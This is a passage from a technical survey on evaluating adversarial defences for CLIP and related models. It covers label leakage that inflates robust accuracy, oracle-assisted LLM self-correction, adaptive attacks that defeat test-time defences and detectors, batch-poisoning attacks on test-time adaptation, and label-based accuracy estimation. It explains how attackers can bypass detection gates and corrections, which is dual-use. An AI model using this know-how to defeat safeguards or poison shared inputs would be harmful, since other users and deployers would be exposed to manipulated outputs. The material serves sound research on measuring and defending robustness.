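They report that the effect disappears with many-step attacks, presumably because the result is less predictable. This does not rule out the effect for PGD, a many-step attack, when the defence works by reversing the attack. Such a defence can benefit from the label without learning anything, whereas their network had to learn to read the label from the image.

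Every step of PGD leads away from the true class, so reversing the movement leads towards it, even if CLIP had misclassified the image before the attack. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "cat" lies along the first axis and "dog" along the second. CLIP gives a photograph of a cat the embedding (3, 4), and so mistakes it for a dog. The attack, which uses the label "cat", moves the embedding to (1, 5). The defender averages the embeddings of several noisy copies, and the noise undoes 90% of the attack, so the average is (2.8, 4.1). Moving the attacked embedding to this point gives "dog", CLIP's original answer. Moving it twice as far gives (4.6, 3.2), which CLIP correctly classifies as "cat", but only because of the attack.

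### ATAC and robust accuracy above clean accuracy

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, describe a defence of CLIP that produced this effect on a large scale. It works in four steps:

1. Make five altered copies $x_i$ of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction.
2. Compute the shift $d_i=f(x_i)-f(x)$ of each copy's embedding from the original, and the average shift $\bar d$.
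3. Measure how well the shifts align, $\tau=\frac{1}{5}\sum_i\cos(d_i,\bar d)$.
4. If $\tau$ exceeds 0.85, replace the embedding with $f(x)+7\bar d$, scaled to length one. Otherwise, leave it alone.

(The formulas and pseudocode in the paper define $d_i$ with the opposite sign, which would push the embedding *away* from the altered copies. This contradicts the paper's explanation and is probably a slip.)

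The idea is that a small rotation partly undoes an attack, so all copies of an attacked image should shift in roughly the same direction, back towards where the image was before the attack. Copies of a clean image should shift in different directions. With two copies that shift equally far, directions 40° apart would give a $\tau$ of 0.94 and trigger the correction, while directions 90° apart would give 0.71 and not trigger it.

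The factor of 7 is very large. Su and Balogh found that any factor of about 3 or more works almost equally well, and they attribute this to the rescaling. If they are right, the corrected embedding depends mostly on the direction of the shift and little on the image's original embedding. That would make ATAC especially likely to pick up any label information in that direction.

ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy over 13 datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT, the next-best method tested. But CLIP's average accuracy on clean images was only 62.6% without a defence and 60.2% with ATAC. On Country211, where the task is to identify the country a photo was taken in, ATAC was right on 65.55% of attacked images and 16.45% of clean ones. ATAC's robust accuracy exceeded undefended CLIP's clean accuracy on all 13 datasets, though only slightly on Oxford Pets.

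Undoing the attack can't alone explain such a result, as was also the case with CSR, the defence that filters out fine detail. Su and Balogh suspected that the attack was leaking the true class, so they tested attacks that contain different amounts of label information on six of the datasets.

| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the true class, limit 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| The same with a limit of 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
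| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD away from the original embedding, no label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The last attack, which aims at a wrong class, fools undefended CLIP about as reliably as the first, but it lowers ATAC's score by 46 points, removing most of its success.

The label may not explain the whole drop. Su and Balogh expect the attack on a chosen class to move the embedding less, which makes the shifts less consistent, so ATAC may also have left more attacked images uncorrected. ATAC's accuracy was about as low under the attack without a label. That result is better evidence, because this attack moves the embedding a long way and should still trigger the correction.

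Once Su and Balogh limit the label information, robust accuracy almost never exceeds clean accuracy, although they say it never does. On DTD, a dataset of textures, ATAC still reached 49.7% against the attack that stops early, compared with 38.5% on clean images. That attack still follows the true label until it succeeds.

They also reply that ATAC's remaining robustness is comparable to that of all rival defences and in most cases better. R-TPT averages 32.6% on the same six datasets under ordinary PGD, so ATAC's lead shrinks from 49 points to 3. Against the attack on a chosen class, ATAC beats R-TPT's result under ordinary PGD on three datasets and falls short of it on the other three. This comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody ran R-TPT against the same attack. ATAC remains competitive in this test, but it no longer more than doubles the best previous result.

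A stronger standard attack doesn't solve the problem. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, ATAC's accuracy on the six datasets was 60.2%, again slightly above its clean accuracy of 59.1%. The version of AutoAttack in this test includes attacks that push toward chosen classes, but AutoAttack usually runs its attacks in turn and keeps the first that succeeds. Against undefended CLIP, the first attack nearly always succeeds, and it pushes images away from the true class.

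### Counting images that were wrong from the start

Malik, Aremu and colleagues measured how often a defence gets credit for images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack. They used over 140,000 images from 12 datasets, and CLIP gets about a third of the images wrong. They attacked *every* image, then applied the correction that AOM and Defend-CLIP use, varying the factor $\alpha$ that sets how far the embedding moves.

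None of the originally misclassified images were classified correctly without a correction, but about two thirds were at the worst settings. Average robust accuracy reached 73.5% at an attack size of 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, although CLIP's accuracy on clean images was only 66.5%. At every attack size, robust accuracy passed 66.5% when $\alpha$ was around 1.4 to 1.5 and kept rising as $\alpha$ increased. Anyone using this test to choose $\alpha$ would therefore pick the largest value they tried.

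In a control experiment, Malik, Aremu and colleagues applied the correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first. Almost none were then classified correctly, which confirms that the information comes from the attack.

At Defend-CLIP's published settings, which are less extreme, leakage raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. These much smaller gains are harder to detect because the inflated accuracy stays well below clean accuracy and looks plausible. The inflation was largest on datasets where CLIP does poorly, since these have the most wrong answers for leakage to correct.

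To fix this, they attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, and run the defence on the others without attacking them. Under this protocol, no setting exceeded 66.5%. They retested the rival defences in their main comparison the same way, so the figures given earlier for ReACT-CLIP and its rivals don't contain this error.

Accuracy that rises with attack strength is a reason to check for leakage, but it can have other causes. Malik, Aremu and colleagues also treat it as proof of leakage. Yet even under their own protocol, ReACT-CLIP does slightly better at 16/255 than at 1/255, because it detects strong attacks more easily.

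The protocol also leaves part of the problem in place, because on images that CLIP originally got right, PGD still moves away from the true class and the defence can still exploit that direction. CLIP's clean accuracy on the six datasets in Su and Balogh's experiment averages 60.8%, so excluding the images that CLIP got wrong could lower ATAC's accuracy from 81.4% to about 61%. The attack on a chosen class lowered it to 35.4%, which shows that the remaining problem matters. ReACT-CLIP's main tests all use attacks that push away from the true class, so its accuracy of about 60% could also be lower against an attacker who picks a wrong class.

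Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in the attack with the class that the model predicts. This leaves a similar gap. When the model classifies an image correctly, the two labels are the same, so the attack doesn't change. Their alternative, an attack towards an unlikely class, avoids this.

### Settings chosen with test labels or knowledge of the attack

Labels can also enter before the final test, when researchers choose a method's settings. Xing and colleagues used two counterattack steps against attacks of size 1/255 and five against attacks of size 4/255. When they varied the number of steps, fewer than three were enough on most datasets for the weaker attack, and too many lowered accuracy. The stronger attack required more steps.

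A defender doesn't know the size of an attack in advance. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the number of steps difficult to set, and recommend no more than three. Their reported results therefore describe two defences, and a defender has to choose one of them or something in between. The version with five steps resists the stronger attack better, but its clean accuracy is almost 4 points lower.

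The threshold in the same method is a better example, because Xing and colleagues set it using only clean images, without class labels or any knowledge of the attack.

Su and Balogh compared thresholds on 2,000 images from each of six datasets and found that 0.85 gave the best balance between clean and robust accuracy. Measuring that balance requires true labels, and the same datasets are also part of their main test. Clean accuracy becomes extremely low at thresholds of 0.7 or less, and the choice of altered copies matters even more. In another comparison, average robust accuracy was 76.6% with the standard flip and rotations, 66.4% with more flips and rotations, and 2.7% with changes of colour.

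The ReACT-CLIP paper also compares its threshold of 0.7 with other values on test data. The figures for 0.7 exactly match the main results, so the comparison used the same 12 datasets and attacks. But the choice of threshold made little difference. Between 0.6 and 0.9, clean accuracy varied by 1.6 points and robust accuracy at 1/255 by 4.4 points, and the differences were much smaller for stronger attacks. ReACT-CLIP also uses the same settings for every attack size, and its accuracy remained stable at 24/255 and 32/255, beyond the range that Malik, Aremu and colleagues used for calibration.

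Picking the best of several settings inflates a result even if all of them are equally good. If ten settings each have a true accuracy of 60% and each is tested on a separate sample of 200 images, the best will score about 65% on average by luck. With 10,000 images each, the best will score less than one point above its true accuracy on average. Researchers usually test all settings on the same images, which reduces the effect further. On large datasets, the bigger danger is that a setting actually suits the tested attack or dataset but fails on others.

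True labels can also enter a test through the choice of when to stop training. In He and colleagues' majority-vote training, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so reporting the peak accuracy would mean using a stopping point that the model's owner could not have found from the reward.

### True labels as a stopping rule

Leakage is most direct when a method can consult the true label while it is working. Researchers call such a source of correct answers an *oracle*. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that earlier work on *self-correction* had used an oracle. In self-correction, a language model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again.

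Two of the earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the true label to decide when to stop. The test program kept a correct answer and made the model retry a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated this with up to two rounds of correction, then removed the label and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options.

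| | First answer | With oracle | Two rounds without oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row with the oracle and fell in every row without it. The drops for GPT-4 are less certain because Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 questions per dataset.

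An oracle that checks answers against the true labels makes even random guessing look like self-correction. Suppose that whenever GPT-3.5's first answer to a CommonSenseQA question is wrong, a program picks one of the other four options at random, and then another if that is also wrong. The two guesses include the right option half of the time, so accuracy rises from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 with two rounds of reviewing reached 89.7%, only slightly more.

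The oracle's main benefit is that it prevents the model from changing right answers. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, spoils a share $c$ of its right answers and fixes a share $w$ of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

$$a(1-c)+(1-a)w.$$

With an oracle, $c$ is zero and every successful fix is a gain. GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K with the oracle. Without it, the same rate of fixing would yield a net gain only if the model spoiled less than 11% of its right answers. This condition is stricter for better models, which have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

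Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than fix a wrong one. Accuracy probably fell so sharply on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often sound relevant, and being asked to review an answer may push the model to pick another one. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier, losing at most 3 points after two rounds with any of three differently worded requests.

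Huang and colleagues also found gains that came from unfair comparisons and not from labels. In one method, several copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. In another method, the request for a correction described the task more fully than the original question did. After they moved the fuller description into the original question, the first answers scored 81.8% and the corrected answers scored 75.1%.

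The models in these experiments are old, and later work gives a more mixed picture of self-correction without an oracle. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task and emphasizes whether the model can check its answer against explicit constraints. This is plausible because a model can count the words in a text with a length limit but has no comparable check for a fact it has misremembered. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that repeated self-correction converges across various tasks as the model becomes less uncertain, although a model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

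*The Calibration Floor* (2026) suggests that many of the gains come from changes in answer format. A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it can miss a right answer in an unexpected format. If it counts 60 of 100 first answers as right and misses another 8 right answers, a revision that only tidies up the format can raise the score to 68. The paper separates format effects from changes in content and finds that format effects dominate in models of up to 12 billion parameters and, provisionally, in one much larger model. A replication with a published protocol didn't reproduce the original gain.

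*The Calibration Floor* also cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that successful self-correction repeatedly depended on reliable error detection. An oracle detects the errors for the method, so a test with an oracle leaves out the hardest part of the task.

### How to read a robustness table

A reader can catch most of these problems with a few checks:

- Compare robust accuracy with the *undefended* model's clean accuracy. If it is higher, the attack is probably leaking labels. If it is lower, there may still be some leakage.
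- Find out whether the researchers attacked every image or only those that the model originally classified correctly.
- Look for a result against an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class or uses no label.
- Check that the clean result and the results for all attack strengths come from the same settings, and see which data the researchers used to choose them.
- If the method revises its answers, check what tells it to stop. Then compare it with a majority vote that uses the same number of responses.

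## Attackers who know the signal

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from tests in which the attacker knows the model but not the defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Label-free defences have usually lost most of their benefit when researchers have tested them this way.

### Why a known signal is a weak barrier

Suppose 1,000 alterations within the permitted limit would make a classifier mistake a photograph of a cat for a dog, and a threshold on embedding drift catches 990 of them. The threshold will catch an attacker unaware of it about 99% of the time, but an informed attacker will look for one of the other ten. A detection rate describes the alterations that a particular attack tends to find, which may be a small fraction of those that exist.

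The attacker can treat the model and its defence as one larger classifier $F$, which includes the drift measurement, the threshold and any correction. The problem then has the same form as an attack on an undefended model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

An attacker who knows the defence can compute anything the defender can compute from the image. The signal adds one condition that the attack must meet, and the attacker can adjust more than 100,000 pixel values to meet it. The attacker also has the true label $y$, and so can check whether the final answer is wrong, which the defender cannot do.

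Some defences contain steps without a usable gradient, use random numbers, or run so slowly that testing many alterations takes a long time. These properties make adversarial images harder to find but do not eliminate them. Certificates from randomised smoothing are an exception, because they cover every alteration up to a given size, whatever the attacker knows.

### Nine defences re-tested

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the model at inference time. Several relied on signals like those used to defend CLIP, such as agreement between two views of an image. The attacker in these tests could know the procedure and all the weights, but not the random numbers a defence would draw.

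The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or 2/255 for the layer-by-layer defence. The last column compares running time with that of the model alone.

| What the defence does | Claimed | Re-measured | Model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the internal state settle in an equation solver | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the internal state layer by layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
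| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the current answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes two views of the image agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Changes the image to suit a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Lowers the score of an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Makes several views consistent | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
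| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every claim was too high, by 5 to 52 points. Four of the defences did worse than the model they were meant to protect. Three of those four lost 2 points or less, and most of the tests used only 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that those three didn't help than that they did harm. The generative model produced the only large gain, from 0% to 33.7%. That is still well below the 49% to 67% that the robustly trained models in the table reach without any defence, and the generative model takes 176 times as long.

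A common mistake in the original tests was to compute the attack against the model alone and then show the altered images to the defended system. AutoAttack made this worse because, by default, it returns the *unaltered* image when it fails to find an error or when the model was wrong to begin with. If the model is already fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images are clean. With the settling defence, robust accuracy was 60.9% on images from AutoAttack and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used an attack that kept its unsuccessful alterations.

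Anti-adversary, which Xing and colleagues later adapted to CLIP, is the defence that raises confidence in the current answer. It shouldn't correct any answers, but it can flatten the loss an attacker tries to follow. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the predicted class, not the confidence, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

The original paper on the layer-by-layer defence argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to push all the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues point out that the defence can fail even when the corrections aren't zero. They rebuilt it and measured 34.5% accuracy against the original kind of attack, below the 50% in the original paper. An attack on the complete system lowered accuracy to 5.6%.

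Two of the original papers reported adaptive attacks, but these did *less* damage than ordinary ones. An informed attacker can always ignore what they know and use the ordinary attack, so such a result means the adaptive attack was poor. Croce and colleagues advise researchers to check for this and to try several kinds of attack, since no single one was the most effective against all nine defences.

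### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

For a defender, only flagging suspicious images instead of correcting them is an equivalent task, up to computing time and a factor of two in the size of the attack. Tramèr (2021) proves this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It succeeds on a test image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and, for every alteration up to size $\varepsilon$, either rejects the result or classifies it correctly. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure, since otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything. Tramèr proves (Theorem 4) that if a detector fails on a share $\beta$ of images at distance $\varepsilon$, one can construct a classifier without a reject option that fails on at most a share $\beta$ at distance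 $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier's error on unaltered images is no higher than the detector's.

The new classifier runs the detector and returns its answer if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input for an image that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that image. Suppose the detector is reliable up to $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for a cat photograph, and an attacker alters the photograph by at most 4/255. The search must find an image, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 from the altered photograph and therefore at most 8/255 from the original, so the detector's answer for it is "cat".

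Theorem 5 is the converse. A classifier that fails on a share $\beta$ of images at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector that fails on at most the same share at $\varepsilon$. This detector rejects an input if the classifier's answer changes anywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of that input, so it may reject some clean images.

The result's main limit is that the search is infeasible in practice for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier exists. But the search requires no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, doesn't obey it.

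The theorem is most useful for checking claims of robustness. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of the claims implied a classifier better than any that existed. This doesn't prove the claims false, but most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke a number of the detectors.

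One detector for handwritten digits was reported to have at least 74% robust accuracy against attackers who could change an image by more than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. Such attackers could often turn one digit into another, so the reported accuracy can hardly be right.

The same arithmetic applies to ReACT-CLIP, whose gate compares drift under weak and strong noise. Among images that CLIP originally got right, about 66.5% of the total, the gate flagged 5% of the clean images and at least 99.7% of those attacked at 16/255. If these rates held for every attack, rejecting flagged images would give a detector with about 63% robust accuracy at 16/255, which would imply a classifier with the same accuracy at 8/255. The adversarially trained CLIP in Xing and colleagues' tests reached 26.54% at only 1/255, though on a somewhat different set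 of datasets. It seems much more likely that the gate's rates hold only for the tested attacks, whose attacker doesn't know the gate exists.

### Adaptive attacks on the defences of CLIP

Su and Balogh tested adaptive attacks on their own defence, ATAC, which moves an image's embedding in the average direction it shifts when the image is flipped or rotated. They also attacked TTC, the counterattack that pushes an image away from its own embedding. An attacker who knows the defence can try to keep the correction from starting, or look for an image that is still misclassified after the correction. The table shows average robust accuracy on six datasets at 4/255.

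| | Ordinary PGD | Correction starts but fails | Correction doesn't start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 76.67% | 7.21% | 24.25% |
| TTC | 16.46% | 1.28% | 2.78% |

Avoiding the correction works less well against ATAC than one might expect, given how easy plain CLIP is to fool. Su and Balogh attribute this to a conflict between fooling CLIP and avoiding the correction. Pushing an image away from the true class tends to make the shifts line up, which starts the correction.

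Knowledge of the defence accounts for only part of ATAC's drop. Undefended CLIP's clean accuracy on these six datasets is 60.3%, so the starting figure of 76.67% must partly reflect leaked labels. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-100 and DTD, were also tested earlier with an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class and ignores ATAC. On CIFAR-100, that attack lowered ATAC's accuracy from 86.3% to 18.0%, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 5.8%. On DTD, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 20.0% under the earlier attack and to 3.3% under the adaptive one.

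Even the low figures are upper limits, since these attacks took only ten steps and a stronger attack could do more damage. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 240 images per dataset. The comparison with TTC may be slightly unfair, because the supplement lists a counterattack limit of 2/255 for TTC in the adaptive test, and the ordinary test used 4/255.

Kim and Um built an attack against MAC, their defence that counterattacks using two views of the image, and also used it on the rival defences. The table shows average robust accuracy on ten datasets. DI²-FGSM is an existing attack that applies random transformations while computing the alteration and doesn't take any of these defences into account.

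| | Ordinary PGD | DI²-FGSM | Attack built against MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 45.2% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| MTA | 25.8% | 14.5% | 29.8% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

The last attack searched for images that MAC gets wrong, without using R-TPT, which tunes the text prompt and combines predictions from many views. R-TPT's 36.2% accuracy, twice MAC's, therefore only measures how well it withstands images made to fool MAC. An attack built against R-TPT could do far more damage, and DI²-FGSM already lowers its accuracy to 20.8%. MTA did better under the attack built against MAC than under ordinary PGD, which confirms that this attack isn't the worst case for the other defences.

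Kim and Um conclude that MAC is more robust than TTC even when the attacker knows MAC's whole procedure. In the table, TTC's worst case is at most 2.4% and MAC's is at most 17.5%. Since both are upper limits, a better attack could still push MAC below TTC. MAC's fall to 21.3% under DI²-FGSM is perhaps the more worrying result, because that attack requires no knowledge of the defence.

### One party's inputs can change another's answers

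An attack on an ordinary classifier affects only the answer for the altered image. When a model adapts at test time to a batch of inputs from several people, each answer depends on the means and variances of the whole batch, so one person's altered images can change the answers for everyone else's images. With TENT, the effect can also carry over to later batches.

The attacker then lacks true labels, as the defender does. They know what their own images show, but the images they want the model to get wrong belong to other people. An earlier attack by Tong Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the true labels of those images. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic and presents an attack that uses changes in the other images' embeddings in place of the labels.

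In the main tests, the attacker altered 40 of the 200 images in each batch, by up to 8/255. The table shows the error rate on the 160 unaltered images when the model adapted with TENT.

| | No attack | Earlier attack, true labels | Earlier attack, pseudo-labels | Label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.7% | 33.6% | 20.7% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.4% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 62.2% |
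| ImageNet-C | 42.3% | 50.7% | 45.1% | 50.6% |

The earlier attack did little damage when it used pseudo-labels, which made adaptation look safer than it is. The label-free attack did about as much damage as the earlier attack did with true labels, and more on CIFAR-10-C. An attacker with true labels could also have run the label-free attack, so the earlier attack evidently wasn't the strongest possible. Altering only 10 of the 200 images raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 24.8%.

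Recomputing the means and variances without the entropy loss was just as vulnerable, with an error rate of 38.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Most of TENT's benefit in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests came from this step, so the most useful part of the method also seems to be what makes it vulnerable. Resetting the weights after every batch wouldn't help much, because the damage occurs within the batch.

The attack requires a lot of access. Rifat and colleagues assume that an insider supplies the model's current weights, and the calculation also uses the other people's images. When the attacker had only the weights from before adaptation, the error rate under TENT was still 36.0%.

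They found that the existing protections helped little:

- Entropy filters, as in EATA, let the altered images through, because their predictions were about as confident as those for normal images, and often more so.
- Sharpness-aware updates, as in SAR, made almost no difference. SAR's error rate on CIFAR-10-C rose from 19.7% to 37.3%.
- Mixing the batch's means and variances with those stored from training lowered TENT's error rate under attack from 38.0% to 33.6% at best. Relying too heavily on the stored values also reduces the benefit of adapting.
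- MedBN replaces the batch mean with median-based statistics, so that a few extreme images have less influence. An attacker can compute the alterations with ordinary normalisation, and they still work on a model that uses MedBN.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a newer protection, a module that developers can wrap around existing adaptation methods. Attacks have also become harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that changes the model's answers only for inputs with a chosen trigger. The model's other predictions still look normal, so an owner who watches for a general rise in odd predictions would probably miss the attack.

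A simpler protection is to give each party separate batches and weights, so an attacker could spoil only their own answers. The batches would be smaller, however, which can make adaptation unreliable.

### What the defender can fairly claim

Defenders can reasonably reply that many attackers don't know which defence they face. Someone who alters images to fool the public version of CLIP and posts them online can't tailor them to every system that might process them. For that attacker, MAC's 45.2% is more relevant than its 17.5%.

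But secrecy gives less protection than it seems to. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. An attacker who can send images to the system can also learn from its outputs. The attack that revealed Anti-adversary's weakness needed 10,000 such queries, but no knowledge of the model or the defence. Limiting the number of queries would make this kind of attack harder.

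The various results therefore support claims about different attackers:

| Result | Attacker for whom it holds |
|---|---|
| MAC's 45.2% or TTC's 39.17% under ordinary PGD | Knows the model's weights, attacks the plain model with PGD, and neither knows the defence nor can test images on it |
| MAC's 17.5% or ATAC's 7.21% under adaptive attacks | Knows the whole defence, but finds nothing better than the attack in the test |
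| A certificate from randomised smoothing | Knows everything, but keeps the alteration within the certified radius |
| TENT's gains on corrupted images | Contributes no images to the batch or to earlier updates |

Defenders also argue that adaptive attacks take longer. Su and Balogh's adaptive attacks took about 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.12 to 0.15 seconds against TTC, which they count as an advantage of ATAC. Even at 0.65 seconds per image, an attacker could still process 10,000 images in less than two hours. The argument is stronger for R-TPT, which took 6.73 seconds per image in Kim and Um's tests. An attack with 100 steps that ran R-TPT once per step would take more than 11 minutes per image. That could discourage someone who wants to alter millions of images, but not someone who needs only one. The defender, meanwhile, needs 6.73 seconds for every image, including those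 that nobody has attacked.

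## Labels gathered before, after or outside the decision

The owner of a deployed model can't get the true label of an input in time to answer it, but may have labels for older inputs and receive some for newer ones. In some tasks, a program or a person can check the answer. These labels and checks add information that the model's own signals lack. However, older labels are useful only if the new data still resemble the old.

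### Estimating accuracy from old labels

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), an estimator that uses old labels to set one threshold on confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled validation inputs. ATC sets the threshold so that the confidence on 100 of these inputs, the number of errors, falls below it. If 250 of 1,000 new, unlabelled inputs fall below the same threshold, ATC estimates 250 errors and an accuracy of 75%.

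The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones. Perhaps only 60 of the 100 validation inputs below it are errors, and the other 40 errors lie above it. The total is still correct, because 40 right answers below the threshold make up for 40 wrong ones above it. With $s$ for the confidence and $t$ for the threshold,

$$\text{estimated error}-\text{true error}=P(\text{right},\,s<t)-P(\text{wrong},\,s\ge t).$$

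The choice of $t$ makes the two terms equal on the validation inputs. ATC assumes that they stay equal on the new ones.

A dog breed missing from the training data could break this assumption. If 100 of the 1,000 new photographs show a breed that the classifier confidently mistakes for a cat, all 100 lie above the threshold and ATC counts them as right. If the two terms balance for the other 900 photographs, the true accuracy is 65%, not 75%.

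Garg and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the better version of ATC gave accuracy estimates that were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. On a set of photographs with 17 classes of living things, ATC's average error was 4.2 points when the new photographs showed the same kinds of animals as the training data, and 11.4 points when they showed new kinds. It was still the most accurate method in that test.

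Labels from other shifts can improve an accuracy estimate, but a method that doesn't use them can still do better. Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of shifts with familiar animals to correct a rival method, which estimates accuracy from the drop in average confidence. On new kinds of animals, the correction reduced the rival method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC's error was 10.2 points without any such labels.

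### Disagreement between two training runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, estimate accuracy with a second model. They train the same network twice on the same labelled data, changing only random choices such as the order of the examples. If the two networks give different answers to 250 of 1,000 new inputs, the estimated accuracy is again 75%.

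This is surprising, because two networks that are each wrong on 25% of the inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of them, if they make identical mistakes, to 50%, if they are never wrong on the same input. The estimate is right only if their mistakes overlap by a particular amount between these extremes.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals their error rate on average, if the predictions of many runs, taken together, are well calibrated. If 90% of the runs answer "cat" and 10% answer "dog" for each photograph in a group, two random runs disagree with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$. If 90% of the photographs do show cats and the rest show dogs, a random run is wrong with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9$, which is also 18%. But if only 70% show cats, the error rate is 34%, while the disagreement rate is still 18%.

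The estimate worked well on ordinary test data, where the true error was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, even for networks that were wrong about half the time. Results under shift were mixed. With pretrained networks on PACS, the dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, disagreement roughly matched the error for most pairs of styles. It did not match for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

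Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and those labels would give the accuracy directly. They also find that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when an owner most needs the estimate. Their simpler proof shows that the expected disagreement depends only on the predicted probabilities. It equals the error rate the runs would have if those probabilities were correct, so a second run provides no outside check.

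ATC was more accurate than disagreement in most of Garg and colleagues' tests. On Amazon reviews, ATC's estimates were off from the true accuracy by 1.6 points on average, compared with 17.9 for disagreement.

A more cautious approach searches for a second model that agrees with the first on the old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. It then uses that disagreement to compute an upper bound on the first model's error under covariate shift. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search misses the model that disagrees most, the bound comes out too low and the true error can exceed it.

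### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses old labels to build prediction sets (the lists of plausible classes described earlier) that contain the true class at a guaranteed rate. It needs a score for each class that is low when the class is likely under the model, such as one minus the class's predicted probability.

To set the threshold for "cat" at 90% coverage, the developer takes 99 labelled photographs of cats that were not used in training, sorts their scores for "cat", and picks the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set includes "cat" whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3. The score of a new cat photograph is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

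This argument works for any model, though a poor one produces large sets. It requires the 99 old photographs and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. An attack that lowers the probability of "cat" makes high scores more likely for the new photograph, so the guarantee no longer applies.

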